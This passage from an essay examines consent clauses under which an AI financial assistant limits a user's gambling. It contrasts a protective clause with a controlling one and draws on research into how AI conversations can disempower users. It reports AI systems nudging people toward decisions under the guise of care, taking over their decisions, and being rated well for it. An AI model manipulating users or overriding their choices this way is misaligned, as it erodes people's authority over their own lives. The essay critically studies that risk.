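Xu and colleagues describe two dangers in such conversations. An AI system may press someone towards a decision under the guise of care, so gently that she doesn't notice, or it may gradually take over decisions that used to be hers. Both can look like consent from outside. Xu and colleagues conclude that a system should never treat agreement as authorisation. Taken literally, this would rule out every consent clause, including one that Mara had considered for a month. Their own explanation supports a narrower rule, which is to look at how she reached the decision: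 whether she had real alternatives, whether the reasons were hers and whether she could have disagreed.

John Christman takes a similar approach to freedom in general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003). He focuses on whether someone formed a desire while aware of other reasonable options open to her, and weighed them, rather than on what the desire is for. This approach has the advantage of treating prudent and imprudent choices alike, since a clause against gambling could fail the test and a decision to gamble could pass it.

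*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) examines how AI systems influence people's decisions, using a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that are not authentically hers, or acts against her own values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next, the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the person.

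Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorting someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. About one in 300 conversations, or roughly 5,000, showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users addressed the AI as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, including financial ones. Others had it write their romantic messages word for word. A few users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

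Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user seemed to become more common, especially after May 2025. The researchers could not tell why, and the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed. Users gave the potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

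A company will be tempted to cite satisfied customers as proof that its consent clauses respect them, but satisfaction cannot prove this if people tend to like conversations that may weaken their judgement. Sharma and colleagues do not treat all deference as harmful. They allow that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer, and they see most danger in deference without informed consent or adequate safeguards. Mara's rule is also a kind of deference, but the user who calls an AI "Master" would probably sign any clause it proposed, so her signature should count for less than Mara's.

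Consent can also reduce a person's choices in ways she doesn't expect. Pistilli and Trevelin call this the "autonomy trap". They write mainly about people who let companies train AI systems on their data. Someone who agrees to share her financial history, for example, may help build the system that later classes her as a poor risk and refuses her a loan. They also describe "consent decay", in which the link between the original permission and later uses of the data weakens as those uses multiply. If the company used Mara's log to improve its products, a lender might learn from it that people who set night-time limits tend to fall behind on their payments.

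Consent often narrows later choices, which is acceptable when the person knows what she is giving up, as when she gives away a bicycle. But when Mara agreed to a limit on betting, she could not have guessed that it would affect her mortgage. To limit such unforeseeable consequences, the company should use her log only to apply the clause and to answer complaints about it.

The company should also keep the assistant from arguing for its own powers. If Mara asks about limits, the assistant can show her a plain list of options, including weaker ones and doing nothing, then wait a day before putting her choice into effect. The company should save what the assistant told her beforehand, so that a reviewer can see how she came to agree. It could also test different descriptions of a clause. If one persuades 10% of customers and another persuades 60%, many of those who signed were probably responding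 to the wording.

### Two versions of Mara's clause

Here is a protective version, which also closes the gap that let six payments of $190 through:

> For 90 days, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., if a payment to a site on the gambling regulator's list would take my total for the night above $200, hold it. Do this even if I tell you during those hours to ignore this clause. Tell me at once what you have held and why. At noon, ask me whether to send it, and do as I say. If I tell you that a payment is not a bet, have a person check within 15 minutes. I can end this clause between noon and 6 p.m. on any day. Keep a log that I can read, and use it for nothing else.

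The controlling version sounds just as caring:

> To support your financial wellbeing, we may delay, reduce or refuse any transaction that our systems flag as harmful to you, and may contact people close to you. We may update what counts as harmful. This authorisation is part of your agreement with us and renews every year. To withdraw it, write to our wellbeing team, which will consider whether withdrawal is in your interests. Our decisions are final.

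| Part | Protective version | Controlling version |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Mara turns it on during the day and confirms it the next day | She accepts it with the terms of service |
| If she declines | She keeps the assistant | She loses the assistant |
| Trigger | Payee, total and time | Whatever the company considers harmful |
| Permitted action | Hold the payment until noon | Delay, reduce, refuse or tell other people |
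| Notice | At once, with the reason | None promised |
| Who decides | The regulator's list and a clock | The company |
| Way out | Any afternoon, without giving a reason | Only if the company agrees |
| Duration | 90 days | Renews every year until the company lets her go |
| Appeal | A person checks within 15 minutes | None |
| Record | She can read it, and it has one use | Not mentioned |

At 1 a.m. on day 40, both versions would stop the $1,000, and Mara would be equally annoyed by either. The protective version would return the decision to her at noon. The controlling version would also let the company stop her from moving her money to a rival, or from lending the $1,000 to a friend whose business the company thought would fail.

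The controlling version could catch a bet that Mara made drunk at nine in the evening, or a transfer to a scammer, and the protective version would miss both. A company might say that it was serving the real Mara, who wants to keep her savings, but Berlin called this "monstrous impersonation." If Mara wants protection at nine o'clock or against scammers, she can add a clause for each.

A protective clause can also become a controlling one through a series of changes that each seem helpful. The company might replace the regulator's list with "gambling or similar activities", then extend the hours, then let Mara opt out only on the first of the month instead of every afternoon. She should therefore have to approve any change that widens the company's power the same way she approved the original clause, once in the afternoon and again the next day. Changes that narrow that power don't need this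 process.
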